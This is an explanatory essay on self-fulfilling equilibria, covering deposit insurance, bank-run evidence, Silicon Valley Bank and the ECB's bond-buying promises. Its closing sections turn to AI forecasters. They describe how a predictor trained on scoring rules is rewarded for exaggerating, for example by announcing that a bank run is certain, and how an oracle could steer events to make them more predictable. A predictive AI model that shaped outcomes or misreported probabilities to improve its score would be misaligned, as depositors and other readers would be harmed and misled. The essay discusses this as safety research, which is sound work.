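Deposit insurance guarantees depositors their money without suspending withdrawals. In a full run, Diamond's bank would owe 128 units and have only 100, so the insurer must be able to cover the other 28. A private insurer would need to hold reserves that could otherwise have been invested. A government can instead tax people, including those who have already withdrawn. The bank can't do this, because it has to pay depositors as they arrive and can't take money back if many others then withdraw.

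The insurance makes waiting safe, so patient depositors wait. If the bank knows how many people will be in need, the government never has to collect the tax. If the number is uncertain, the government may have to collect it even without a panic. Diamond and Dybvig show that a well-designed tax can still give depositors the ideal insurance in that case, but they warn that a bad enough tax could leave people worse off than they would be with no insurance.

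This is backing in the same sense as a government's promise to buy money at a very low price, but it has to be much larger. If between 57 and 78 people withdraw, each of them gets 1.28 for certain. To make waiting at least as good as withdrawing whatever others do, the insurer therefore has to guarantee at least 1.28 to those who wait. With that guarantee, the calm outcome no longer depends on confidence that others will not run. Government policy counts as a fundamental, so a fundamentals-only rule would keep the calm outcome and exclude the run.

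The cost is moral hazard, which means that people take more risk when somebody else bears the loss. As Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness* explains, a bank with insured deposits knows that a risky investment won't set off a run. Suppose a bank owned by shareholders owes its depositors 105 units. It can make safe loans that will be worth 110, or risky loans that are equally likely to be worth 150 or 50:

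| | Safe loans | Risky loans, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the loans | 110 | 100 |
| Shareholders receive | 5 | 22.5 |
| Insurer pays | 0 | 27.5 |

The risky loans are worth 10 less on average, but the shareholders prefer them because the insurer covers the losses. Uninsured depositors would have demanded higher interest or taken their money elsewhere, but insured depositors have no reason to.

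Goldstein and Pauzner describe another form of the problem, in which each bank promises too much to people who withdraw early because the bank doesn't bear the full cost of a run. Diamond and Dybvig still expected deposit insurance to be worth having, but only if what banks can do is also regulated. They also considered a central bank that lends to banks in trouble. If banks expect it to rescue them all, they have a reason to finance long-term assets with short-term deposits and let the central bank absorb the loss when interest rates change.

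### Runs in the laboratory

In experiments, people run on banks with no bad loans when they doubt that enough others will wait. Jasmina Arifovic, Janet Hua Jiang and Yiping Xu had groups of subjects play depositors many times, and varied how many had to wait for waiting to earn more than withdrawing. Runs were rare when only a few had to wait and common when nearly everyone did. In between, groups with identical incentives ended up with different outcomes. Similarly, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, people cooperated mostly when they needed little confidence in their partners.

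Arifovic and Jiang later added random announcements, or sunspots, that had no effect on payoffs. Subjects followed them mainly in the middle range, where it was hard to guess what others would do. Sunspots can therefore set off runs, at least in a laboratory, but a rule that excluded sunspots would make little difference at banks where depositors are already nearly all confident or nearly all afraid.

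### Which banks fail

Records of real bank failures suggest a larger role for fundamentals. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) studies most commercial banks in the United States from 1863 to 2024, including about 70 years before federal deposit insurance. The 2025 version of the paper reports data on about 37,000 banks, of which more than 5,000 failed.

Runs were common before deposit insurance, and deposits fell by an average of 13% immediately before a bank failed, compared with 2% after insurance began. But the banks that failed were usually in trouble already. A bank among the worst 5% for both insolvency risk and reliance on expensive funding had more than a 25% chance of failing within three years.

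Correia and colleagues used simple accounting measures to predict which banks would fail within a year. Given one bank that later failed and one that did not, their method ranked the failing bank as riskier 86% of the time before deposit insurance, and over 90% of the time in modern data. Failures with runs were as predictable as failures without them. If sunspots set off runs on healthy banks at random, nobody could have predicted the resulting failures from the banks' accounts.

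This doesn't rule out self-fulfilling runs on weak banks. In Goldstein and Pauzner's model, people run when fundamentals are poor, and a sunspot might also be more likely to cause a run at a bank that people already distrust. To separate these cases from insolvency, *Bank Failures*, a review of the evidence by Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), compares the value of a bank's loans if it stays open with their value if a run closes it.

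Suppose a bank has 10 in cash, loans with a face value of 90, and deposits of 90. After paying out its cash, it still owes 80. If the loans are worth less than 80, the bank is insolvent even if nobody panics. If a run would close the bank and destroy 20% of the loans' value, they have to be worth at least 100 for everyone to be sure of repayment. A self-fulfilling run is therefore possible if the loans are worth between 80 and 100, which includes their face value of 90. More capital can remove this possibility without deposit insurance. If the owners had put in another 10 and the bank had taken only 80 in deposits, the range would be 70 to 87.5, and a bank whose loans were worth their face value would be safe from such a run.

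Failed banks in the historical data repaid 75% of their debts on average. A bank that repaid 75% would have been solvent before it closed only if closing it destroyed at least a quarter of its assets' value. In the 2025 paper, Correia and colleagues estimate that runs on solvent banks account for less than 8% of failures before deposit insurance existed if closing a bank destroys none of its assets' value, and 22% if it destroys a fifth. Examiners at the time blamed runs and shortages of cash for less than 2% of failures.

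Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz had given runs a much larger role in their history of the Great Depression. Friedman called the Bank of the United States, which failed in December 1930, a "perfectly good bank" that a run had brought down. Later researchers found that the bank had lent heavily against property in a falling market and used fraud to hide its weaknesses, and that examiners had known about its problems well before it failed.

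When a bank is insolvent, there is no equilibrium in which every depositor gets her money back, so a rule that selects the fundamental outcome discards nothing. The evidence suggests that most banks that failed were in this situation. But counting failures misses solvent banks that survived runs. The review finds that such banks usually survived because other banks helped, investors put in more capital, the bank gave a public sign of its strength, or it suspended withdrawals. Many depositors are also slow to react to bad news, so withdrawals by some are less likely to set off withdrawals by others. Some of these protections are forms of backing, and without them runs might have destroyed more banks that were sound.

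### Silicon Valley Bank

Three of the four largest bank failures in American history, those of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, began in spring 2023. Each bank had a massive run before it failed, according to American Banker's *Banks most at risk of failing share these three red flags*. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew about $42 billion on 9 March and asked for about $100 billion more the next day. Most of the money deposited there was above the $250,000 federal insurance limit and therefore uninsured.

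The run followed a real loss. The lecture notes *Bank Runs and Failures* report that the banks that failed in March 2023 had lost heavily on long-term securities. When interest rates rise, existing bonds that pay the old, lower rate lose value. For example, if a ten-year bond pays 1.5% a year and the market rate rises to 4.5%, the bond's price falls from 100 to about 76. Diamond and Dybvig had warned that banks would take this kind of risk if they expected a rescue.

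Such a bank may still be able to repay everyone if its depositors leave their money in it at very low interest until the bonds mature, but not if they move their money to a bank that pays the market rate. Its solvency then depends partly on what depositors do, and so on what they expect one another to do. The run is therefore hard to classify under a fundamentals-only rule, because the fall in bond prices was a fundamental but its effect on the bank depended on expectations.

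On 12 March, the US authorities guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, including those above the insurance limit. Large depositors at other banks may now expect the same treatment. That would make them less likely to run, but also less likely to check what their banks do with the money.

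## The European Central Bank's 2012 promise to buy government bonds

Governments usually borrow again to repay loans that fall due, so like banks they depend on people's confidence. Calvo (1988) showed in *Servicing the Public Debt* that government debt can have several self-fulfilling equilibria. Lenders who fear a default charge more interest, and the extra interest can cause the default.

### Two interest rates for one government

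Suppose a government needs to borrow 100 for a year. Lenders can earn 3% elsewhere without risk, and they care only about their average return. Next year the government will be able to repay up to 120 with probability 0.9, and up to 105 with probability 0.1. If it owes more than it can repay, it defaults and lenders get nothing.

At 3% the government owes 103, which it can repay even in a bad year, so lenders are content with 3%. But if they expect a default in a bad year, they need a rate r that makes up for it:

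0.9 × (100 + r) = 103

This gives r = 14.4. The government owes 114.4, which it can repay in a good year but not in a bad one. It defaults with probability 0.1, as lenders expected.

| Interest rate | Government owes | Defaults in a bad year? | Lenders receive on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 103 | No | 103 |
| 5% | 105 | No | 105 |
| 6% | 106 | Yes | 95.4 |
| 10% | 110 | Yes | 99 |
| 14.4% | 114.4 | Yes | 103 |

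Competition between lenders would bring a rate of 5% down to 3%. At 6% or 10%, lenders would earn less than they could elsewhere, so the only equilibrium besides 3% is 14.4%.

The higher rate doesn't make lenders any better off on average, but it hurts the country. In the model in *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises with Long Stagnations* (Ayres, Navarro and colleagues, 2023), a default reduces a country's output, and the government repays when that costs less. Suppose a default in a bad year would cost the country 105, so it would repay up to that much. At 3% it pays 103 in either kind of year. At 14.4% it pays 114.4 in a good year and defaults in a bad one, losing 105, for an average loss of 113.5. Before anyone knows which kind of year it will be, the low rate is therefore a Pareto improvement, worth 10.5 to the country on average. If the year turns out well, lenders would rather have charged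 14.4%.

As with bank runs, a policymaker can't use a fundamentals-only rule to choose between the two equilibria. They might instead apply a looser version of the rule, and leave any interest rate alone if it accurately reflects the risk of default. The 14.4% rate passes this test, because the chance of default really is 10%. But the risk exists only because the rate is so high, so the policymaker would give up the better outcome.

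The government could also escape by borrowing less. With the same ability to repay, the possible rates are:

| Amount borrowed | Possible interest rates |
|---|---|
| Up to 91.7 | 3% |
| 91.7 to 101.9 | 3% or 14.4% |
| 101.9 to 104.9 | 14.4% |
| More than 104.9 | Nobody lends |

A government that cut its spending by 8.3 would be safe from a loss of confidence. Ayres and colleagues call such a cut "endogenous austerity". The fear of a high rate can therefore do harm even if the government never pays that rate.

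All of this assumes that the government has to raise a fixed sum today. If it sold a promise to pay 103 next year, lenders would know that it could keep the promise, and they would pay 100 for it. But if they offered only 90, a government that needed 100 would have to promise more, which could cause the default they feared. *Multiplicity in Sovereign Default Models* distinguishes this mechanism from one described by Harold Cole and Timothy Kehoe, in which the government may be unable to refinance its old debt.

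### When the low rate is not an equilibrium

Now suppose the government can repay only 100 in a bad year. At 3% it would owe 103 and default then, so lenders would receive only 92.7 on average. They would refuse to lend at 3%, so 14.4% is the only equilibrium left.

If a central bank promises to buy the bonds at 3%, the result depends on what the government can repay in a bad year. If it can repay 105, private lenders who believe the promise will hold the bonds at 3%. The central bank may never have to buy any, and it would lose nothing if it did.

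If the government can repay only 100, private lenders will sell all their bonds to the central bank. The central bank then loses 103 in one year out of ten, or 10.3 a year on average. The government gains the same amount on average, because it pays 103 instead of 114.4 in good years and still defaults in bad ones. The promise is then a transfer to the government from whoever bears the central bank's losses.

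So the problem was confidence rather than fundamentals if the government could always have repaid at the low rate. That is hard to find out, even afterwards, because in nine years out of ten, a government that can find only 100 in a bad year still repays everything it owes at 3%.

Calvo suggested a ceiling on interest rates as another possible remedy. If a government that can always repay 105 refuses to pay more than 5%, lenders have no reason to fear a default, and only the 3% equilibrium remains. Under the same ceiling, no one would lend to a government that can repay only 100 in a bad year.

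### Draghi's speech and the bank's terms

Euro area members borrow in a currency that none of them controls. De Grauwe and Ji (2013) argue in *Self-fulfilling crises in the Eurozone* that this exposes them to self-fulfilling crises. The British government can always get pounds from its central bank to pay bondholders, though this may cause inflation. Spain can't create euros, so its lenders have to worry that others will stop lending.

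Investors measure this worry by the spread, the difference between a country's bond yield and Germany's. A bond's yield is the return a buyer gets at the current price, so it rises when the price falls. Ayres and colleagues report that Italian and Spanish spreads were close to zero from the start of the euro until April 2009, but were above 5 percentage points by the time the European Central Bank (ECB) announced its bond-buying programme in 2012.

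By 26 July 2012, the yield on Spain's ten-year government bonds had reached a record 7.6%, according to BBC News' *ECB will act to save euro, says Mario Draghi* (2012). That day Draghi, the ECB's president, told an investment conference in London that the bank would do "whatever it takes to preserve the euro" within its mandate. *Mario Draghi sends strong signal that ECB will act* (Milliken and Zaharia, 2012) reports that he added, "believe me, it will be enough." The yield fell back to 7%.

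On 2 August, Draghi announced that the ECB might buy government bonds. The ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012) set out the terms on 6 September. The bank would buy bonds from investors, not directly from governments, and would concentrate on those with one to three years left to run. It set no limit in advance on how much it would buy. It would also use other means to withdraw the money it created, so that the purchases would not add to the money supply.

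To qualify for bond purchases, a country had to accept an economic programme from the euro area's rescue funds. The ECB kept full discretion over whether to start buying, and it could stop if the country broke the programme's conditions.

The ECB also agreed to be treated like any other creditor in a default, because a central bank that insists on being paid first can frighten other lenders. Suppose a country owes 100 and can repay only 60. If the central bank holds 40 of the debt and has priority, the other lenders get 20 of the 60 they are owed, compared with 36 if all creditors are treated equally.

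Draghi defended the programme using the terms of Calvo's model. In the *Introductory statement to the press conference (with Q&A)* (Draghi and Constâncio, 2012), he described large parts of the euro area as being in a "bad equilibrium", where expectations could reinforce themselves. But he said policy mistakes had put countries there. He argued that purchases without conditions would not work, and that reforms alone would take too long because of the bad equilibrium.

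### What happened to yields

Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2014), in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements*, measured how yields changed on the day of each of the three announcements and the day after. The total changes over these six days, in percentage points, were:

| | Two-year bonds | Ten-year bonds |
|---|---|---|
| **Spain** | −2.34 | −1.15 |
| **Italy** | −1.99 | −0.82 |
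| **France** | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| **Germany** | +0.08 | +0.23 |

Yields fell most on the short-term bonds that the ECB planned to buy. More than half of the fall in Spanish and Italian two-year yields came after Draghi's speech but before anyone knew the terms of the purchases. On 2 August, ten-year yields in both countries rose by about 0.3 percentage points, and Spain's had not come back down by the end of the next day.

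Other news on those days could also have moved yields. Altavilla and colleagues compared 151 kinds of economic release with what forecasters had expected, and removed the effect of the surprises. This reduced the estimated falls in two-year yields only slightly, to 2.09 percentage points in Spain and 1.75 in Italy. When they tracked yields for up to five days after each announcement, the falls persisted.

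No country had asked for the programme by August 2014. Ayres and colleagues add that in most of the affected countries spreads fell below 2 points without the ECB buying any bonds. Spreads should fall in this way if a government can repay at the low rate and lenders only lack confidence. If Spain could not have repaid, investors would have accepted the ECB's standing offer to buy their bonds.

But the ECB had not made a standing offer, since it named no price and would buy only after a country had accepted conditions. Investors may have kept their bonds because they thought the ECB would rescue them later if necessary. A promise of a future transfer also lowers yields today, and it costs nothing unless things go badly.

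Altavilla and colleagues also estimated the effect on the wider economy. They used a statistical model of four countries to compare its forecast for the three years after the announcements with a scenario in which Spanish and Italian two-year yields were lower throughout by the amounts above. By the end, output in the lower-yield scenario was higher than forecast by 2.0% in Spain, 1.5% in Italy, and less than half a percent in France and Germany.

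The model gives only about an 80% probability that the promise raised output in Spain and Italy at all. It also assumes that yields would have stayed higher for three years without the promise. Yields might have fallen anyway as governments cut their deficits. Alternatively, Spain might have defaulted or left the euro, in which case the estimate is much too low.

### Panic, debt or fear of leaving the euro

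De Grauwe and Ji tried to separate panic from fundamentals using data from 2000 to the third quarter of 2011, before the ECB's promise. They estimated how spreads depend on a country's debt, growth, competitiveness and foreign borrowing. They then measured how much spreads moved together each quarter in ways these variables did not explain. For comparison, they did the same for 14 countries with their own currencies, including Britain, Japan and the United States.

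By the end of the period, spreads in Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain were about 5 percentage points higher than fundamentals could explain. The countries with their own currencies showed no such rise, although many had just as much debt. De Grauwe and Ji attribute most of the increase in Spain's spread to market sentiment, as well as about half of the increase in Ireland and Portugal. In Greece, they attribute about 60% of the increase to worsening fundamentals.

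"Sentiment" here means whatever the listed variables leave out. It could include panic, but also hidden bank losses or a well-founded fear that growth would stay low for years. The comparison with Britain has a similar problem. After 2008, each extra 10 percentage points of debt relative to national income went with a spread about 1.2 points higher in the euro area and 0.2 points higher elsewhere. De Grauwe and Ji take this as a sign of fragility, but even a calm lender would charge more to a government that can't create its own money.

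Other economists think lenders had ignored real risks for years and then noticed them. Saka, Fuertes and Kalotychou (2014), in *ECB Policy and Eurozone Fragility*, cite several studies that support this view, including one by Carlos Caceres and coauthors that found that fundamentals were the main cause of rising spreads in late 2009 and early 2010. They point out that the two views are hard to separate, because fundamentals matter in both. In models with several equilibria, panic is possible only when fundamentals are neither very good nor very bad.

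Saka and colleagues tested the panic view by comparing how the price of insurance against a government default moved in the year before Draghi's speech and the year after. Before the speech, bad news about Spain also raised the price for Italy, Belgium, France and Austria, but afterwards it no longer did. They conclude that the promise stopped a panic. The promise would also have had this effect if investors had come to believe that the ECB would cover any losses, so the result doesn't rule out a transfer.

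Evidence from the governments' own borrowing suggests otherwise. Luigi Bocola and Alessandro Dovis argue that a government afraid of losing its lenders would choose longer-term loans so that it had to refinance less often. According to Ayres and colleagues, governments chose shorter terms during the crisis, which led Bocola and Dovis to conclude that expectations played only a minor role.

Ayres and colleagues find that expectations can cause a crisis only when growth has been low for a long time. In their version of the Spanish economy, the government cuts borrowing to avoid the high rate, so a loss of confidence causes austerity but no jump in spreads. That result assumes a 1% chance each year that lenders turn pessimistic. At 25%, the figure they use for Argentina, the model predicts frequent Spanish defaults. They acknowledge that their choice of probability is arbitrary, so the model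 can show that a self-fulfilling crisis was possible in Spain but not how likely it was.

Draghi emphasised a different fear, that countries would leave the euro. If lenders see a 10% chance that a country will leave and repay them in a new currency worth 30% less, they will charge about 6.2% instead of 3%, even if they are sure the government will never miss a payment. This fear can also be self-fulfilling, if high interest rates drive the country out. But if voters would choose to leave anyway, the extra interest compensates lenders for a real risk.

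### The Bundesbank's objections and the court ruling

Draghi told reporters that one member of the ECB's council had dissented, but he did not say who. Jens Weidmann, then president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, publicly opposed the purchases, which he regarded as close to financing governments by printing money. In an opinion for Germany's Constitutional Court later that year, the Bundesbank argued that yields differ partly because some governments manage their finances better than others, and that nobody can reliably separate this effect from that of unfounded fear. It also denied that keeping every country in the euro was the central bank's job, and warned that taxpayers in other countries would bear any losses.

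In the example, these objections are right if the government can repay only 100 in a bad year and wrong if it can repay 105. The ECB could not be certain which case was closer to the truth for Spain or Italy. Its conditions partly addressed this problem, because a government that has to cut its deficit is more likely to be able to repay. They also reduce moral hazard, which was a worry with deposit insurance too. Saka and colleagues report that core members of the euro area feared that unlimited purchases would let careless governments postpone reforms.

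The Constitutional Court doubted that the programme was legal and referred the case to the European Court of Justice, which ruled in favour of the ECB on 16 June 2015. The judges accepted that the programme was monetary policy and did not break the ban on lending to governments. They checked the ECB's economic analysis only for obvious errors, so their ruling doesn't settle whether Spain and Italy were in a bad equilibrium.

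The ruling also requires the ECB to wait for some time after a government issues a bond before buying it, and bars it from announcing purchases in advance, so that investors can't count on selling to it. The promise therefore has to leave investors in some doubt, unlike deposit insurance.

Saka and colleagues also cite Giancarlo Corsetti and Luca Dedola, who show that a central bank's promise is credible only if a treasury will cover its losses. The ECB would need that support from many governments, some of which opposed the programme.

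### The 2022 instrument

Italian spreads were widening again by July 2022, when the ECB raised interest rates for the first time in eleven years and introduced a second promise, the Transmission Protection Instrument. Like the 2012 promise, it sets no limit in advance on purchases, but it covers bonds with up to ten years left to run and doesn't require a rescue programme. Instead, the ECB considers whether a country follows the European Union's budget rules, has sustainable debt and avoids serious economic imbalances.

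The ECB may use the instrument only if a country's borrowing costs have risen by more than its fundamentals justify, a judgement the Bundesbank thought impossible. To make it, the ECB has to estimate what the risk of default would be if lenders were calm. Checking that the yield matches the current risk isn't enough, because in a panic a rate of 14.4% would match it too.

French spreads widened in June 2024 after President Macron called an early election. Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, described this as a repricing rather than disorderly trading, and the bank did not intervene. By late 2025 it had not bought any bonds under the instrument.

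## An AI predictor that may not choose among self-fulfilling answers

A central bank can change what investors expect by making a promise, and a trusted forecaster can do it just by publishing a forecast. Suppose a newspaper's AI system announces the chance of a run on a bank, and depositors read the announcement before deciding whether to withdraw. In this example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), announcing a probability p makes the actual probability

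f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

This is a reaction function, which gives the probability of an event once people have read the prediction and acted on it.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance of a run |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 77% |
| 90% | 90% |

A prediction is self-consistent if it is still correct after people have reacted to it. Here 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, so a system that only has to be right could announce any of them. The 60% prediction is fragile because, near 60%, each extra percentage point announced adds about 1.2 points to the actual chance. If the newspaper kept correcting its prediction, it would end up at 10% after starting at 55%, or at 90% after starting at 65%.

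At least one self-consistent prediction exists whenever small changes in the announcement cause only small changes in the actual probability. The actual probability can't be below an announcement of 0% or above an announcement of 100%, so the two must be equal at some announcement in that range. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) credits the general result to Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and to Herbert Simon, who published it in 1954 in reply to claims that correct public predictions of social events were impossible. There is only one self-consistent prediction if the actual probability always changes by less than the announcement does, but there can be several if people react more strongly than that.

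Machine-learning researchers call this subject performative prediction. They often study models that are retrained on data the models themselves have influenced. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a model as stable if retraining it on such data produces the same model. Retraining can therefore settle on one self-consistent answer without anybody having chosen it. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that retraining may converge to a stable point that is suboptimal and possibly unfair.

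### Accuracy is not a neutral goal

A natural way to train a predictor is to penalise its errors. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a forecaster who announces probability p receives a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. This rule is strictly proper, meaning a forecaster who can't affect the event minimises her expected penalty only by announcing the probability she believes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes forecasts don't affect the event, and that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

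If the newspaper's system can affect the event, the expected penalties are:

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A system that minimised its expected penalty would announce that a run was certain. The announcement overstates the danger, but it makes the outcome easier to predict, which lowers the penalty by more than the inaccuracy raises it. Depositors' losses do not count towards the penalty.

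The same thing can happen when only one prediction is self-consistent. Suppose that prediction is 70%, and each percentage point the system announces above 70% adds a quarter of a point to the actual chance. Announcing 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.210. Announcing 80% raises the actual chance to 72.5% and reduces the expected penalty to 0.205, so the system does better by exaggerating.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule rewards an inaccurate answer in this way under some reaction function. Under fairly mild assumptions about which reaction functions are likely, a best-scoring prediction short of certainty is almost never self-consistent. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring prediction as close as they like to a self-consistent one. But these rules must penalise the same error vastly more at some probabilities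 than at others, and they still reward the system for choosing either the highest or the lowest self-consistent prediction. With three or more possible outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily accurate predictions.

All of this assumes a system that takes its own influence into account when it maximises its score, and a trained system may not do that. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Oesterheld's co-authors Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, considers a predictor trained on historical data. Its answers had no influence on those events, so the data can't show what it will do once people read its answers. It might learn to just report its estimates, which takes less calculation than working out which report would score best. Suppose that announcing an 80% chance and announcing a 30% chance are both self-consistent. A system that maximises its score will announce 80%, because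 that outcome is more predictable, but one that only reports its estimates has no reason to prefer either, so something else has to determine which it announces.

### Asking for the better outcome

Rubi and Johannes reject the obvious tie-break, which is to choose the answer that is better for people, because it brings back a problem that predictors are meant to avoid. Researchers hope that an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions, will be safer than one that acts in the world to achieve goals. An oracle that selects the best outcome needs a good account of what is best, and has to use its influence to bring that outcome about. Its designers then face the alignment problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want.

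Rubi and Johannes prefer an oracle that ignores the consequences of its own predictions, though they say nobody yet knows how to train one reliably. They also worry that an oracle could use its influence to make events more predictable, since the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead. One prediction about a bank couldn't cause that outcome, but a capable system answering many questions would have many chances to shape events.

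They offer one reason why self-consistent predictions should usually look good to the people who read them. If an oracle says that a founder will take a certain job and regret it, she won't take the job, so the prediction isn't self-consistent. But they add that this protection fails when each person has a reason to go along with a bad prediction. Someone who reads that share prices will fall has a reason to sell, and a depositor who reads that a run is likely has a reason to withdraw. The protection is therefore weakest when several people have to coordinate, as in the bank example.

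### Answering as if nobody will read the answer

One way to keep the predictor from choosing is to have it predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call a system trained to do this a counterfactual oracle. After the oracle answers, a random event determines whether anyone sees the answer. Usually people do, but the oracle has already been switched off and gets no reward. Occasionally the answer stays hidden, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Because the oracle can earn a reward only when nobody has read its answer, its best policy is to predict what would happen in that case. For a yes-or-no question, this prediction is the baseline, the probability of the event if the predictor says nothing.

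This removes the choice, but the answer may be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rorke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 when people saw a prediction of 6. Only a prediction of 10.5 would have remained correct after people saw it. Training reduced the error to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

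Heitzig objects that asking what would happen if nobody read the answer describes the wrong world. Anyone who reads the answer knows that the premise is false. This objection matters less for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when people ask about future risks, they want predictions that will turn out false because someone acted on them. If a town will flood unless somebody repairs the dam, the useful answer describes the flood. But a founder deciding whether to leave her job needs to know what will happen after everyone has seen the forecast.

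Self-fulfilling answers can also return through other oracles. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices as if nobody will read its own answer but people will read the other's, so the two are in equilibrium only when both give a self-consistent answer. People may also ask one oracle slightly different versions of the same question. If one answer stays hidden and they read the next, the hidden answer no longer describes a world without predictions.

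### Committing to as little as possible

A second form of the ban lets the predictor consider its own influence but fixes the rule for choosing among self-fulfilling answers. In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe a system that the research organisation LawZero is building to understand the world without having preferences about it. They want training to give the system no information about whether its estimates led to good or bad results. During training, they would ask it questions of the form "what would be the probability of this event if you answered q?" for many values of q. The answers trace out the reaction function, and several values of q may be self-consistent. In a footnote, they say that the choice among these values can ignore consequences, for example by picking the prediction that "commits the least about the future".

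They don't define commitment. If it means confidence, the least committal prediction is the one closest to 50%. Choosing that prediction would be the opposite of what a scoring rule rewards, but it would still select an outcome. In the bank example, the system would announce a 60% chance of a run, which is much worse for depositors than the 10% it could have announced with equal accuracy. The 60% prediction is also the fragile one, since a small disturbance could move it to 90%.

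The number a predictor chooses has consequences even if the predictor ignores them when choosing it. Heitzig's proposal is a third form of the ban, in which the predictor doesn't choose a single number.

### The smallest self-consistent set

Heitzig's oracle reports a credal set, which is a set of probabilities instead of a single number. It might answer "30% or 40%", or "anything from 10% to 40%". The reaction function f now has to cover every possible set, so f(C) is the probability of the event when the oracle reports the set C. If the oracle reports the empty set, which amounts to declining to answer, the result is the baseline.

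Defining a set as self-consistent if it contains the resulting probability is too weak, because the set of all probabilities from 0% to 100% always passes. The definition also doesn't always give a single smallest set. If announcing 10% makes 10% come true and announcing 90% makes 90% come true, both one-number sets pass and no smaller set does, so the oracle still has to choose between them.

Heitzig therefore asks for more. Someone who reads "30% or 40%" might settle on 30% and act on that, and the report gives her no reason not to. The report should still be correct if she does. He requires that

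C = { f(C′) for every C′ contained in C }

The set on the right contains the outcomes that would occur if people adopted all, any part, or none of the answer. The report must include all of these outcomes and no others.

To find the smallest set that meets this condition, start with the empty set and keep adding the results. Suppose people react as follows:

| Oracle's answer | Resulting probability |
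|---|---|
| No answer | 40% |
| 40% | 30% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 30% or 40% | 30% |
| 90% | 90% |

The empty set leads to 40%, so the oracle adds 40% first. Announcing 40% leads to 30%, so it adds 30% next. Every subset of "30% or 40%" leads to either 30% or 40%, so the oracle stops there and reports that set. It never adds 90%, even though announcing 90% would make it come true.

The method works because adding a number to a set never removes a possible result. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that any procedure with this property has a smallest solution. When the numbers approach a limit without reaching it, Heitzig adds the limit to the set. If the answer has no effect on the event, the smallest solution contains only the ordinary prediction.

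Every set that meets the condition must contain the baseline, because the empty set is a subset of every set, so "90%" alone doesn't qualify. Heitzig's objection to counterfactual questions seems to apply here too, since once the oracle has announced 90%, nobody is in the situation where it gave no answer.

### The founder's startup

Heitzig's main example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which affects how hard everyone works and how much money comes in. If the oracle announces a single probability p, the actual chance of success is

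g(p) = p − (25/36) × (3p + 1) × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.8) × (p − 0.9)

Announcing 10%, 80% or 90% therefore makes that forecast correct, though the 80% forecast is fragile. If the oracle doesn't answer, the chance is 40%.

A counterfactual oracle would announce 40%, and the chance would fall to 31%. If the oracle corrected its answer to 31%, the chance would fall to 23%, and further corrections would lead to 17%, 14%, 12% and eventually 10%. Corrections of this kind starting from 40% never get past 80% to the good outcome.

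To find the smallest set, Heitzig also needs to know how people react to several numbers at once. He assumes that they respond to the midpoint m of the range, but that a wide range unsettles them and pulls the result back towards the baseline. If the width of the range is w, the chance of success is

(1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4

Building up the set from nothing adds 40% first, then 31%. Announcing 31% alone leads to 23%, and announcing "31% or 40%" leads to 27%, so 23% and 27% are added next. In Heitzig's computer calculation, the final set contains every value from 10% to about 26% and some isolated values up to 40%, but not 80% or 90%.

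A set with gaps like this is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers oracles that may report only unbroken ranges. He proves that the smallest range runs from the baseline to the self-consistent prediction that repeated correction would reach, if two conditions hold. First, a higher announcement never lowers the result. Second, announcing a range never leads to a result outside those that announcing its individual numbers would produce. The startup example breaks the second condition, but its smallest range is still 10% to 40%.

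His other variant treats every self-consistent single number equally by reporting the smallest set that meets the condition and contains all of them. For the startup, that set is everything from 10% to 90%.

### What the founder gives up

Heitzig doesn't rank the outcomes, but the example makes it possible to compare them. Suppose success would be good for the founder, her employees and her investors, and would harm nobody else. If the oracle announced 90%, it would be right, and the startup would have a 90% chance. If it reports the smallest set, which runs from 10% to 40%, the midpoint is 25% and the width is 0.3, so the chance is

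0.82 × 0.185 + 0.18 × 0.4 = 0.22

This report is also correct, because 22% is in the set. But everyone involved would have been better off ex ante if the oracle had announced 90%. They would even have been better off if the founder had never asked, since her chance would then have been 40%.

Listing the good outcome doesn't bring it about either. The even-handed report has a midpoint of 50% and a width of 0.8, which gives a chance of

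0.52 × 0.417 + 0.48 × 0.4 = 0.41

This is almost the same as giving no answer. The exact figure depends on Heitzig's assumption about how ranges unsettle people, but the difficulty is more general. Ana and Ben already knew that their joint project would pay 9 each if both invested. Each needed a reason to expect the other to invest, and a list containing both outcomes doesn't give them one.

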